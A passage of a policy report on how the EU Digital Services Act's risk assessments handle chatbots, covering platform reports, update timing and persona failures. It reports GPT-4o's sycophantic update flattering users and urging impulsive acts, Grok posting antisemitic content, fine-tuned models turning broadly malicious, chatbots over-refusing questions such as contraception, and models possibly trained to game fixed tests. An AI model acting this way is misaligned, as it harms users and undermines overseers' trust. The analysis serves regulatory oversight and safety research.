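X did discuss generative AI in general, writing that AI tools had made potentially illegal content more likely, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform", and that its rules apply however a user made the content. This treats AI images as coming from elsewhere, although X offered its own image generator for much of the period. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), which compares the first two rounds of reports on elections and civic discourse, distinguishes between "structural" and "misuse" framings of risk, and X's account of AI is almost entirely about misuse.

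The 2026 reports discuss AI at greater length. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies called AI an emerging threat in 2025 but considered it across all kinds of harm a year later. Google added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A chatbot can cause these harms in a private conversation, without anyone posting anything.

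X acknowledged in 2026 that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir report that the company treated this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. By then the European Commission had been investigating Grok's images on X for months. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. That figure doesn't show how many AI videos went unlabelled or whether the labels helped anyone.

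*Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a study for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compared the 2025 risk assessments of Snap and YouTube with documents from US lawsuits. Among its safeguards for its chatbot, My AI, Snap described rules and practices to prevent people from making illegal or prohibited content with its AI tools. It also described Family Center, parental controls that let parents switch off a teenager's access to the chatbot. The rules and practices address what users do with the AI. Family Center could also protect a teenager from what the AI writes, but only if a parent has joined and changed the setting. According to Scott and Jahangir, in 2026 Snap added to its assessment the risks of children under 13 using the app and of minors being recruited into crime.

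Chapman and Steinberg (2026) explain in *Measuring Risk*, their earlier study of Meta and TikTok, that Meta instead organises its 2025 reports on Facebook and Instagram around 22 "problem areas", which match the company's internal teams and policies. They find that this structure suits Meta's organisation but does not clearly connect a product's design to its risks. A single weakness in Meta AI, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user writes, could worsen self-harm, eating disorders and bullying at once. If a separate team assesses each problem, perhaps none of them will examine the tendency itself.

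Companies also remove a lot from the public versions. X's 2025 report leaves out many of the enforcement and complaint figures, so outsiders can't check the grades based on them. Full versions are hard to obtain. The European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission committed maladministration by withholding X's first report, which it had received in September 2023. She has maintained that finding, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026).

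### What the companies measure internally

The US lawsuits show that some companies know far more about their risks than they publish in the EU. Many of the cases concern harm to minors, and the courts have released internal studies, messages and testimony. Chapman and Steinberg's two studies compare this material with the companies' 2025 assessments. They write that Meta's and TikTok's assessments "communicate stated policies, but they do not assess".

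In its EU assessment of Instagram, for example, Meta wrote that account recommendations could "connect bad actors to minors" and described tools for identifying suspicious accounts. According to internal figures that the US plaintiffs cite, the feature recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three months of 2023, and 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request. A regulator could use figures like these to see whether the tools were working. Meta published some numbers in the EU, such as the 4.6 million items that Facebook removed under its child exploitation policy in early 2025, but a removal count can rise because moderation improved or because the problem grew.

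The companies also knew how few people used some of their safety tools. Chapman and Steinberg give these figures from the court documents:

| Safety tool | Uptake | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's daily screen-time limit | 77–91% | Yes |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | About 1.5% | No |
| TikTok's sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% | No |
| Instagram's break reminder | 0.4% of teenagers | No |
| Instagram's parental supervision | 0.38% of young US users | No |
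| Facebook's parental supervision | 0.15% of minors | No |
| Snapchat's Family Center | 0.33% of teenagers | No |

The Snapchat figure matters most for chatbots because parents can use Family Center to switch off My AI. If only 0.33% of teenagers were in Family Center, at most 0.33% had a parent who could do this, and probably fewer had one who did. Chapman and Steinberg also quote an internal Snap document that describes Family Center as "extremely hard to find in the app". In another, an employee wrote that the first goal was "to have a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to". Snap's EU assessment mentions Family Center more than 40 times without giving its uptake.

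High uptake doesn't prove that a tool works either. TikTok switched on its daily limit for everyone, but its managers would accept at most a 5% fall in the time minors and heavy users spent on the app. A plaintiffs' expert reports that in TikTok's own tests, the screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Some of TikTok's heaviest teenage users were spending more than four hours a day on the app.

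Google lists break and bedtime reminders as safeguards in its EU assessment, but as recently as 2025, YouTube staff wrote that they "don't know if" these reminders work. Snap's head of user research testified that her team had never studied mental health.

Most of this evidence concerns US users, some of it is several years old, and much of it comes from plaintiffs, who chose documents that helped their case. The document behind the Snapchat figure remains under seal, and the plaintiffs give no date for it. None of the uptake figures directly concerns a chatbot. Still, the documents show that large platforms can measure outcomes by age group, feature and time of day, and that several routinely do.

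### Equivalent measures for a chatbot

A company could adapt many of these measures to a chatbot with data that it already collects:

| Measure on a social platform | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Share of a random sample of public posts that break the rules (Snap) | Share of answers that break the rules, by type of request and language |
| Daily time spent by typical and by the heaviest users in each age group (TikTok) | Daily time and messages for the same groups |
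| Late-night use and repeated short sessions (Meta) | Late-night conversations and repeated returns to the chatbot |
| Uptake of parental controls (Snap and Meta) | Share of minors for whom a parent has limited or switched off the chatbot |
| Change in screen time after a reminder (TikTok) | Change in use after a break reminder, or in calls to a helpline after the chatbot suggests one |

The heaviest users need separate figures because averages hide them. Suppose 99 teenagers each spend two minutes a day with a chatbot and one spends five hours. The average is about five minutes, which would not seem worrying. TikTok's internal analysts avoided this problem by looking at the top 10% and top 1% of users, and they labelled more than six hours a day as "objective harmful usage".

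The useful figure is the share of harmful replies among conversations where the risk arises. Ten harmful replies in a million is a low rate, but it is less reassuring if most of the million answered requests for things like recipes and only 20 users asked about suicide. For a chatbot that people confide in, the company should also report long conversations separately, since a model that answers the first message well may answer the two-hundredth badly.

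Providers should count mistaken refusals as well as harmful answers. A chatbot that refuses every question about sex or politics will give very few harmful answers on those subjects, but it will also refuse to answer a teenager who asks about contraception. A refusal rate would help providers weigh freedom of expression when they choose safeguards under Article 35.

Private conversations are harder to sample than public posts. If staff read a teenager's messages to My AI about depression, they may learn something about the product but also intrude on the teenager's privacy. Companies can reduce the intrusion by using automated classifiers, removing names, or testing the chatbot with invented conversations. Invented conversations carry the least privacy risk, but testers may not think of everything real users write.

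### Mitigation and the official guidance

After scoring its risks, a provider must choose measures to reduce them. In 2025 X reported that it had connected its systems to StopNCII, a service that helps people block intimate pictures of themselves. The service makes a digital fingerprint of the picture, and participating platforms look for matches. This helps someone whose former partner threatens to post a real photograph, but it is much less useful against pictures made by Grok, because the victim has nothing to fingerprint until the chatbot has made the picture.

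X's plans for the following year were vague. It wrote that it would "continue to iterate" on its policies and improve its automated moderation, but it set no target to measure success. It removed its plans on illegal content and fundamental rights from the public version.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are more specific. They explain how platforms can meet Article 28 of the DSA, which requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. Under the guidelines, platforms should not switch on AI chatbots for minors automatically or encourage minors to use them, and should warn minors that chatbots can be wrong. The guidelines aren't binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with them. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them.

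An auditor can easily check a default setting by opening a new account for a 15-year-old and seeing whether the chatbot is already there. Because few families change the settings, a default may also matter more than any parental control. Article 28 applies to online platforms but not to search engines, so it doesn't directly cover ChatGPT. OpenAI must still reduce risks to minors under Article 35 and could use the Article 28 guidelines as a model.

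The Commission's 2024 election guidelines also cover generative AI. They advise the largest services to test their AI tools before elections, direct voters to official information and warn users about possible errors. A provider can follow most of this advice and still have a chatbot that gives the wrong voting date. Neither set of guidelines specifies how often a chatbot may fail.

The European Board for Digital Services and the Commission must also report each year on the most prominent recurring risks and on good ways to reduce them. The second report, dated 1 July 2026, presents the DSA's risk rules as a key safeguard for minors. It identifies built-in AI features as a source of added risk, so providers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen harm from those features. But the report isn't guidance on compliance, so providers can't rely on it to know when they have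 done enough.

### The platforms' case

Providers can reasonably object that nobody has told them what a good assessment looks like. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures without defining an acceptable level of risk. X had to assemble its method from several sources, including a British consultation on a different law. X also argues that in many areas it could not reduce the remaining risk to a negligible level without restricting the service too much and infringing users' rights. This is surely true for a general chatbot, since no developer can guarantee that a model will never produce a harmful answer.

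Even careful measurements of problematic use can disagree. Analysts at Instagram estimated that 11.7% of its US teenage users showed at least one late-night sign of problematic use. When they included night-time use more generally, the estimate rose to 18.3%. Attachment to a chatbot is newer and probably harder to define. A lonely person who talks to one every evening may be getting worse or may be coping better, and the number of messages doesn't show which. Chapman and Steinberg want clearly defined metrics, and in their second study they call on researchers, companies and others to develop shared measures of problematic use, which suggests that such measures don't yet exist.

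Official guidance doesn't always settle the matter either. Pornhub has again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor rejected the argument, according to Scott and Jahangir.

A provider that measured a risk honestly and chose a debatable threshold can reasonably cite the lack of benchmarks in its defence. But the lack of benchmarks is a poor reason to leave a chatbot out of the assessment altogether, because Article 34 already requires providers to look for risks. It also does not explain why companies keep so many of their own figures private. TikTok's managers could state to the percentage point how much viewing time they were willing to lose to a safety tool, so a company can also state how much harm it will tolerate and let others judge the figure.

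Publishing such figures carries a legal risk. In March 2026 one US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, and another found Meta liable for failing to protect children. A company that publishes its chatbot's failure rate gives future plaintiffs much more evidence to use against it than a competitor that only describes its policies. X wrote that nobody should use the results of its assessment "for other regulatory or litigation purposes". If the Commission required the same few figures from every provider, honest companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for publishing theirs.

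## Model updates between yearly assessments

Suppose a platform finishes its yearly risk assessment in late August 2025 and changes its chatbot on 1 September. If the company does not have to assess the change earlier, the yearly cycle deals with it like this:

| Date | Event | Time since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | The company changes the chatbot | None |
| Late August 2026 | The next yearly assessment covers the change, and the Commission receives the report | About 12 months |
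| Late November 2026 | The company publishes the report | About 15 months |

The companies publish their reports around late November each year. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert dates the second full round to late November 2025. Some companies had still not published their reports when Scott and Jahangir reviewed the 2026 round on 1 December.

The wait can be longer because a report's figures stop months before the report is finished. TikTok's count of videos labelled as AI-generated, for example, ends on 31 March 2026. A feature that TikTok launched on 1 April would first affect that count in the 2027 report, which will probably appear almost 20 months after the launch. Asking the Commission for a report isn't quick either. One complaint about a withheld report lasted from September 2024 to May 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation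 on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025).

A chatbot can change a lot between yearly assessments. Grok's sexualised images spread, X introduced restrictions and the Commission started its investigation, all between two assessments.

OpenAI has published a fuller history of an earlier period. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each update could combine many smaller adjustments, and OpenAI also rewrote the system prompt in an emergency. At that rate, a chatbot would have about six major updates in 15 months, so the public would be reading about a version that users no longer had.

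### The assessment before a launch

The DSA, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), addresses changes between yearly assessments by requiring an ad hoc risk assessment before a provider deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified" under Article 34. It defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact".

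In ordinary language, a function is something a user can do with a service, such as editing a photograph or talking to a chatbot aloud. It does not have to produce content. WhatsApp, for instance, has added an incognito mode for AI chats that makes past conversations disappear immediately. The Commission is "monitoring" it, according to MLex's *WhatsApp’s AI incognito mode under 'monitoring' for possible EU AI Act breach* (2026). Such a function protects privacy, but it can also make a risk worse by making the harm harder to find. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, the company might have no record of the conversation.

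The phrase "risks identified" could also cause trouble, because it could mean either every risk that Article 34 requires the provider to look for or only those the provider has already found. The broader reading makes more sense. Under the narrower one, a platform that had left its chatbot out of the yearly assessment could argue that a new function affected no identified chatbot risks, so a poor yearly assessment would excuse it from the ad hoc one as well.

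The provider makes the first decision about whether a function meets the test, and must make it before launch, when it has the least evidence. The Commission can disagree, demand documents and open proceedings, but only once it knows about the change. If the provider decides that an update is routine without telling the Commission, the Commission may not find out until something goes wrong.

If the function meets the test, the company must do the assessment and write a report. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the company must submit the report before launch. Article 42 is slightly looser, requiring the company to send the results "without undue delay" once they are complete. A company that finished its assessment on Monday and launched on Tuesday might argue that it could send the report on Friday.

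A company does not need the Commission's approval and can launch the function on the same day it submits its ad hoc report. The Commission can then use the report against the company. The public may not see the report any sooner, because the publication deadline depends on the yearly audit. A report from October could stay private until the following November.

### TikTok Lite

The best-known case under this rule concerns TikTok Lite, which TikTok launched in France and Spain in spring 2024. The app's rewards programme let users earn points for watching videos, liking content and inviting friends to join. The Commission worried that the programme would encourage addictive behaviour, especially among children.

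On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for its risk assessment by the next day. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings. It then gave TikTok until 23 April to submit the assessment and until 3 May to provide other information, according to EUbusiness (2024). TikTok submitted the assessment on 23 April, as Table.Media's *DSA* (2024) reports, and suspended the rewards a day later.

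TikTok said it had assessed the app before the launch. Mateescu (2025), in *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, quotes a passage from the Commission's decision that mentions a "Critical Impact Risk Assessment" dated 31 March 2024. According to TikTok, this document gave the results of a preliminary assessment for the two trial countries. Its title includes "No.2", which suggests that TikTok had already done at least one other such assessment. Mateescu had to request access to the document, almost a year after its date.

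The Commission's case over TikTok Lite's rewards programme ended on 5 August 2024, 105 days after it opened. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made these commitments binding. It did not find a breach or impose a fine, as Communications Daily's *EC Closes TikTok DSA Case After Platform Ends Lite Rewards Program* (2024) reports.

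The TikTok Lite case is most useful for chatbots because it shows that even a small launch can require an assessment. The Commission acted while TikTok's trial was still limited to two countries. It also showed that it could act within days and that it expected to receive the assessment itself. But because the case ended in commitments, the Commission never had to say how large an impact must be to count as "critical". TikTok Lite was also easy to notice because it was a separate app with its own name and a points scheme, whereas a new version of a chatbot's model may look identical to the old one on screen.

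### What the auditors asked for

The yearly audits could have helped to define the test. The explanatory text for the Commission's audit rules, published by the Council of the EU, lists assessments made before new functions are introduced among the duties for which auditors need technical expertise. According to a recital in the rules on EUR-Lex, audits may need to take place more than once a year.

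In practice, the auditors mostly left platforms to decide when a change required an ad hoc assessment. Albert found that auditors in at least three first-round audits recommended clearer internal policies on when to start one: KPMG for AliExpress, Deloitte for Booking.com and EY for Google Search. They also recommended training staff to recognise when an assessment was due. They did not name any feature that the company should have assessed before launch, which, as Albert points out, would have required them to propose a threshold for "critical impact".

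Clearer internal policies are still useful. If a policy requires a lawyer to review every new image feature, the company is less likely to launch one without considering the DSA. But a company could also write a very clear policy under which almost nothing counts as critical, and an auditor who checks only whether staff followed it would find nothing wrong. Albert concludes that this approach leaves platforms largely setting the standards by which others judge them.

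### The wait for Meta's assessment

Meta AI was a test case for applying the rule to a chatbot. Meta began introducing the assistant in 41 European countries in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*, the European version could not create or edit images, or answer questions about them.

The Commission had received no information when the launch of Meta AI began, according to *Meta rolls out new artificial intelligence functionalities in EU* (Stieffatre). *Meta's AI tool still not cleared for use by EU Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson then said "certain aspects" of Meta AI fell under the DSA and that the Commission was awaiting a risk assessment. The spokesperson did not say which aspects. Meta replied that it had been "fully transparent" with the Commission and was confident it was complying with the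 law.

On 2 June, about ten weeks later, the Commission was still waiting for Meta's report but expected it "shortly", according to *Meta yet to file AI chatbot risk assessment report* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, had told a member of the European Parliament the same and promised to check the documents for compliance, as reported in *Meta to submit AI chatbot risk assessment 'shortly,' EU's Virkunnen says* (MLex, 2025).

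It is not publicly clear whether Meta filed the assessment after that, or how the Commission judged it. The yearly assessment of Facebook and Instagram was due in late August, so a few more weeks of delay would have made the ad hoc report almost redundant. In December 2026 the Commission provisionally found fault with Meta's risk assessments, but that case concerns scam adverts.

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok five days after its first request, but there is no public sign that it gave Meta a firm deadline. It may have had good reasons to treat them differently. A scheme that pays people to watch videos has an obvious link to addiction, whereas Meta could argue that a text assistant without image tools was unlikely to have a critical impact. If Meta did argue this, the Commission's answer would have been useful to every other company with a chatbot. Instead, those companies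 could see that a large platform had launched a chatbot to millions of people, had still sent no assessment more than two months later, and had faced no public penalty.

### Three kinds of change

**A new image tool** is the easiest case. If Meta added photo editing to the European version of Meta AI, it would clearly be a new function. Its impact would depend on the tool. A tool that only brightened photographs would probably not need an ad hoc assessment, but one that could realistically change a person's clothes would, because its makers could foresee people using it to make sexualised images. The Commission's case against X over Grok includes the charge that X filed no ad hoc report.

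It is hard to decide whether a new model version counts as a new function. The chat window looks the same to the user, but the new model may be more persuasive or worse at recognising someone in distress. If the version also adds an ability, such as remembering past conversations, the company has deployed a new function, but it can reasonably say it has not if only the answers change.

The Commission could reply that a chatbot's function is to answer people, so a large enough change in its answers amounts to a new function. That reading fits the purpose of Article 34, which covers a service's "design or functioning". But it stretches the meaning of "functionalities", and a company facing a large fine would surely challenge it in court. Commission guidelines would at least warn companies before a dispute arose.

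**An edited line in a system prompt** looks even less like a new function, since it may be a single sentence that users never see. Most such edits are harmless, like an instruction to give shorter answers. But a few words can do serious damage, as xAI found when it changed Grok's prompt in July 2025.

Editing a chatbot's prompt is like changing a platform's content rules, since both alter behaviour without adding a feature. Meta loosened its rules on derogatory language in early 2025. Meta says in its 2025 risk reports that it assessed the risks beforehand and took measures to reduce them (Bernard, 2025, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*). If Meta can assess a change to the wording of its user rules, it can also assess an important change to the wording of a chatbot's prompt. But Meta published this claim only with its yearly reports, months after the change, and readers cannot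 easily check how thorough the assessment was.

### A routine update that went wrong

The second problem is that a company has to recognise a critical impact in advance, and even a generous reading of "functionalities" would not solve it. OpenAI failed to do so when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

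OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree too much. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

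OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update.

The rest took less than a week:

- OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday.
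- By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT was not yet a designated service, so the DSA did not require OpenAI to assess the update. But the duty would probably have made little difference. OpenAI did not announce the change in advance and expected it to be "fairly subtle", so it would not have concluded that the update was likely to have a critical impact on users' well-being. The whole episode could also have begun and ended between two yearly assessments, so the next one would have come too late.

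OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its own testers had a vague feeling that something was off. A regulator could fairly criticize the decision to launch on these grounds, and OpenAI accepts that the decision was wrong. It would be harder to make such a feeling a legal trigger for a full report to the Commission, because managers would then have a reason to stop asking testers how a model felt.

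### Ways to close the gap

One remedy is to approve planned changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical software. A maker applying for permission to sell a product can include a plan that sets out what it expects to change, how it will test each change and what results the change must achieve. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

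A similar plan for a chatbot might let a company retrain the model as often as it liked, provided each version passed fixed tests on self-harm, sexual images and election information. A version that failed would need a full ad hoc assessment or have to stay off the market. This would suit products that change every few weeks, and the company would know the rules in advance.

The FDA's plans are part of an approval system, and the DSA has none. The Commission could still describe a good plan in guidelines, or accept one as a binding commitment to settle a case, as it did with TikTok's promises. It would have to be careful, because a company could use an accepted plan as a defence when something went wrong. A plan would also miss problems that its tests don't cover. OpenAI's April update might well have passed a plan written in 2024, since nobody would have included a test for sycophancy. The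 company has since said that it will add such tests to its release process, and plans should likewise gain new tests after each failure.

The Commission could make "critical impact" clearer by setting numerical thresholds, such as requiring an ad hoc assessment whenever a new version of a model at least doubles the rate of harmful answers. If a provider sent the same 10,000 prompts about self-harm to both versions and got 20 harmful answers from the current one and 60 from the new one, the new version would need an assessment. The test has to be about this large because 100 prompts would probably miss such rare failures.

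A threshold like this applies to new models and prompt edits as easily as to new tools, so nobody has to argue about what counts as a function. But if companies choose their own test prompts, they can choose easy ones. They may also train their models to do well on a fixed set, so the Commission would need to keep some of the prompts secret and change them regularly. Some changes would need an assessment regardless of the test results. Opening a chatbot to 13-year-olds for the first time, for example, would greatly change the risks even if the model's answers stayed the same.

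A version log is less ambitious and much cheaper. For every model update, the company would record the time, what changed, who approved it and the test results. It would also keep the old prompts, filters and model weights so that someone could rerun the earlier version. If a parent complained about a conversation on 3 October, the Commission could find out which version was running that day. The DSA already requires providers to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but a change that never led to an assessment may leave no such documents.

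OpenAI admitted that its release notes had not said enough about the April update, and promised to announce even subtle changes to the public and explain their known limitations. A log for the regulator should contain more than these public notes, since details about filters could help people get around them if published.

Companies can release an update to a small share of users before everyone else. Suppose a new version gives a harmful answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day. A full release would cause about 100 harmful answers on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would cause about one. However, the company would learn about the problem more slowly, because one harmful answer among 100,000 conversations is easy to miss.

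Staged release also depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI tested the April update on a small number of users, and their approval was part of what misled the company. It has since planned an extra phase for some updates in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback. Their feedback may be more informative than a thumbs-up, but volunteers are probably more interested in AI than most people and may not include those most at risk. The TikTok Lite case suggests that, for designated services, a limited trial is already a deployment. A company that tests a risky new function on 1% of its European users should therefore do the ad hoc assessment before the trial starts.

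Some failures will get through all these checks, so regulators also need to hear about them quickly. On 19 November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services discussed developing a "crisis and incident protocol". The Board gave no details, so it is too early to say whether the protocol will cover chatbots.

A protocol for smaller incidents would be useful, because the DSA's existing crisis rules are for extraordinary threats to public security or public health and would not normally cover a chatbot that flatters people for five days. The protocol could specify which failures a company must report, how soon, and to whom. It could require a short notice within a day or two, covering what the chatbot did, roughly how many people it affected and whether the company had restored an earlier version. The full analysis could follow. OpenAI published its detailed account of such an incident on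 2 May, four days after it began the rollback, so a deadline of a week or two for a first explanation seems realistic.

### Safety fixes

The strongest objection to stricter rules on updates is that they would also slow down repairs. When OpenAI edited its system prompt that Sunday night, it made the kind of quick, untested change that a regulator might want to prevent. If it had first needed a two-week assessment, people would have kept using the sycophantic version until about 11 May. Companies might also put off small improvements to avoid the paperwork, or combine them into one large release, which would make the cause of any new problem harder to find.

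The DSA does not require companies to assess every change in full. It requires an ad hoc assessment only when a new function is likely to have a critical impact. Switching off a function or restoring the previous week's model does not deploy a new function, so neither requires an ad hoc assessment. The Commission could state this explicitly so that the DSA does not deter companies from undoing a bad update.

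Companies could make other urgent fixes immediately if they reviewed them soon afterwards. The review is necessary because, for example, a filter that blocks every conversation containing the word "suicide" will also block people asking where to get help. A company could install the filter, record it in the version log, and check within a few days how many harmless conversations it had blocked.

An exception to the ordinary tests for safety updates would have to be narrow, since a company could describe almost any update as a safety improvement. It could cover changes that remove a function, restore an earlier version or tighten a filter, all of which the Commission could confirm from the log. A model retrained for safety should still go through the ordinary tests, because an update can cause problems even when each part looks like an improvement, as OpenAI's April update did.

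## Persona failures

A chatbot's persona is the character its replies suggest, including its name, tone, opinions and claims about what it is. A persona failure occurs when a chatbot takes on or slides into a character that is harmful, deceptive or unintended. The cause can be a model update, a deliberate design choice or a conversation that lasts for weeks. After an update in April 2025, for example, GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

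### How a chatbot gets its character

A base model's training text includes novels, sermons and online arguments, so the model can imitate many characters. Fine-tuning makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default inside three open models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers a network calculates on its way to each word, to get a point. In all three models, the main difference between the points was how much the role resembled an ordinary AI assistant, with consultants and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. The researchers call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

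Lu and colleagues found that a base model arranged the roles in nearly the same way as the fine-tuned models did. Fine-tuning therefore seems mostly to select from characters the model already learned from its training text. They conclude that fine-tuning ties a model only loosely to the assistant character.

The operator's system prompt and the conversation can both change the model's default persona, because the model receives the earlier messages along with the newest one. If the earlier messages are full of insults, an insulting reply becomes more likely unless the training or the system prompt outweighs them.

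### Grok's antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code that gave instructions to the @grok account on X. The update accidentally restored "deprecated" instructions, which were no longer supposed to be in use, according to a company statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before X disabled the chatbot. In central Europe, that was from about 8 a.m. until midnight.

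xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces its findings, which blame three instructions:

- to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- to reply like a human, keep it engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

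None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and the hatred came from the threads. When someone tagged Grok under a hateful post, the model received the post as part of its input, along with an instruction to match the post's tone. The instructions about causing offence and being engaging made a restrained or neutral answer less likely. xAI wrote that the instructions led Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings, including any hate speech" in the same thread. Grok's reply then became a public post in that thread, so if another user tagged Grok underneath, the next input could include Grok's own hateful words.

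There is no good public figure for how many people saw the posts, but they reached far enough that Grok's remarks about Polish politicians prompted a complaint to the European Commission and Turkey blocked some of its content, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. X froze the account on Tuesday evening, but people could still talk to Grok privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. The account returned on Saturday.

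xAI's explanation may be incomplete. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that over the 4 July weekend the company had also changed Grok's published system prompt. The new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". These lines are not among the three that xAI blamed. They may have contributed anyway, but an outsider could not repeat the ablations without the full set of instructions and the model.

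The case fits Article 34's category of illegal content, since EU law requires member states to criminalise public incitement to racial or religious hatred. It also concerns human dignity and non-discrimination. The remarks about politicians might count as a risk to civic discourse, but that argument is weaker because rude comments about politicians are usually legal.

xAI was in the best position to foresee the failure. An instruction to copy the tone of posts on X has an obvious weakness, and a tester could have found it by tagging Grok under a few hateful threads. Grok had also caused a controversy in May, as Dataconomy notes. It was harder to foresee that a code change would restore old instructions. Even so, xAI could have caught this by comparing the full text that the model received before and after the update, which is an ordinary precaution in software.

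Yearly reporting was of little use for this incident. X's 2025 assessment covered the year to the end of June, about a week before the posts, and left out Grok anyway. The next report appeared more than 16 months after the incident. The incident also lasted only 16 hours, about 0.2% of a year, so a yearly average could easily hide it, however severe it was. A dated list of incidents would show it much more clearly.

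### Narrow training with broad effects

A prompt edit is at least readable. Fine-tuning can change a chatbot's character in ways that nobody would guess from the training examples.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call this emergent misalignment.

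In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a class. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent matters, because a model that learns to harm unsuspecting users also learns to play the sort of character who would do that.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and again got broad misalignment. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many individual features, and identified ten features out of 2.1 million that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most powerful represented what they call a "toxic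 persona". Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where persona features come from. By strengthening single features in open models, they produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

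Persona vectors are a simpler tool for the same purpose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer collects answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and answers that do not. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

The developer can then measure how strongly the trait appears in a new answer, or subtract some of the vector to weaken the trait. Lu and colleagues report that earlier work used such measurements to detect character changes from fine-tuning. A platform could use the method to check each new version of its chatbot, but only if it can see the model's activations, which a company that rents a model from another developer usually can't.

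How often this happens outside the laboratory is uncertain. Most of the experiments trained models on deliberately bad, machine-written data, which no platform would choose to use. When Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. About 200 harmless examples were also enough to reverse the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

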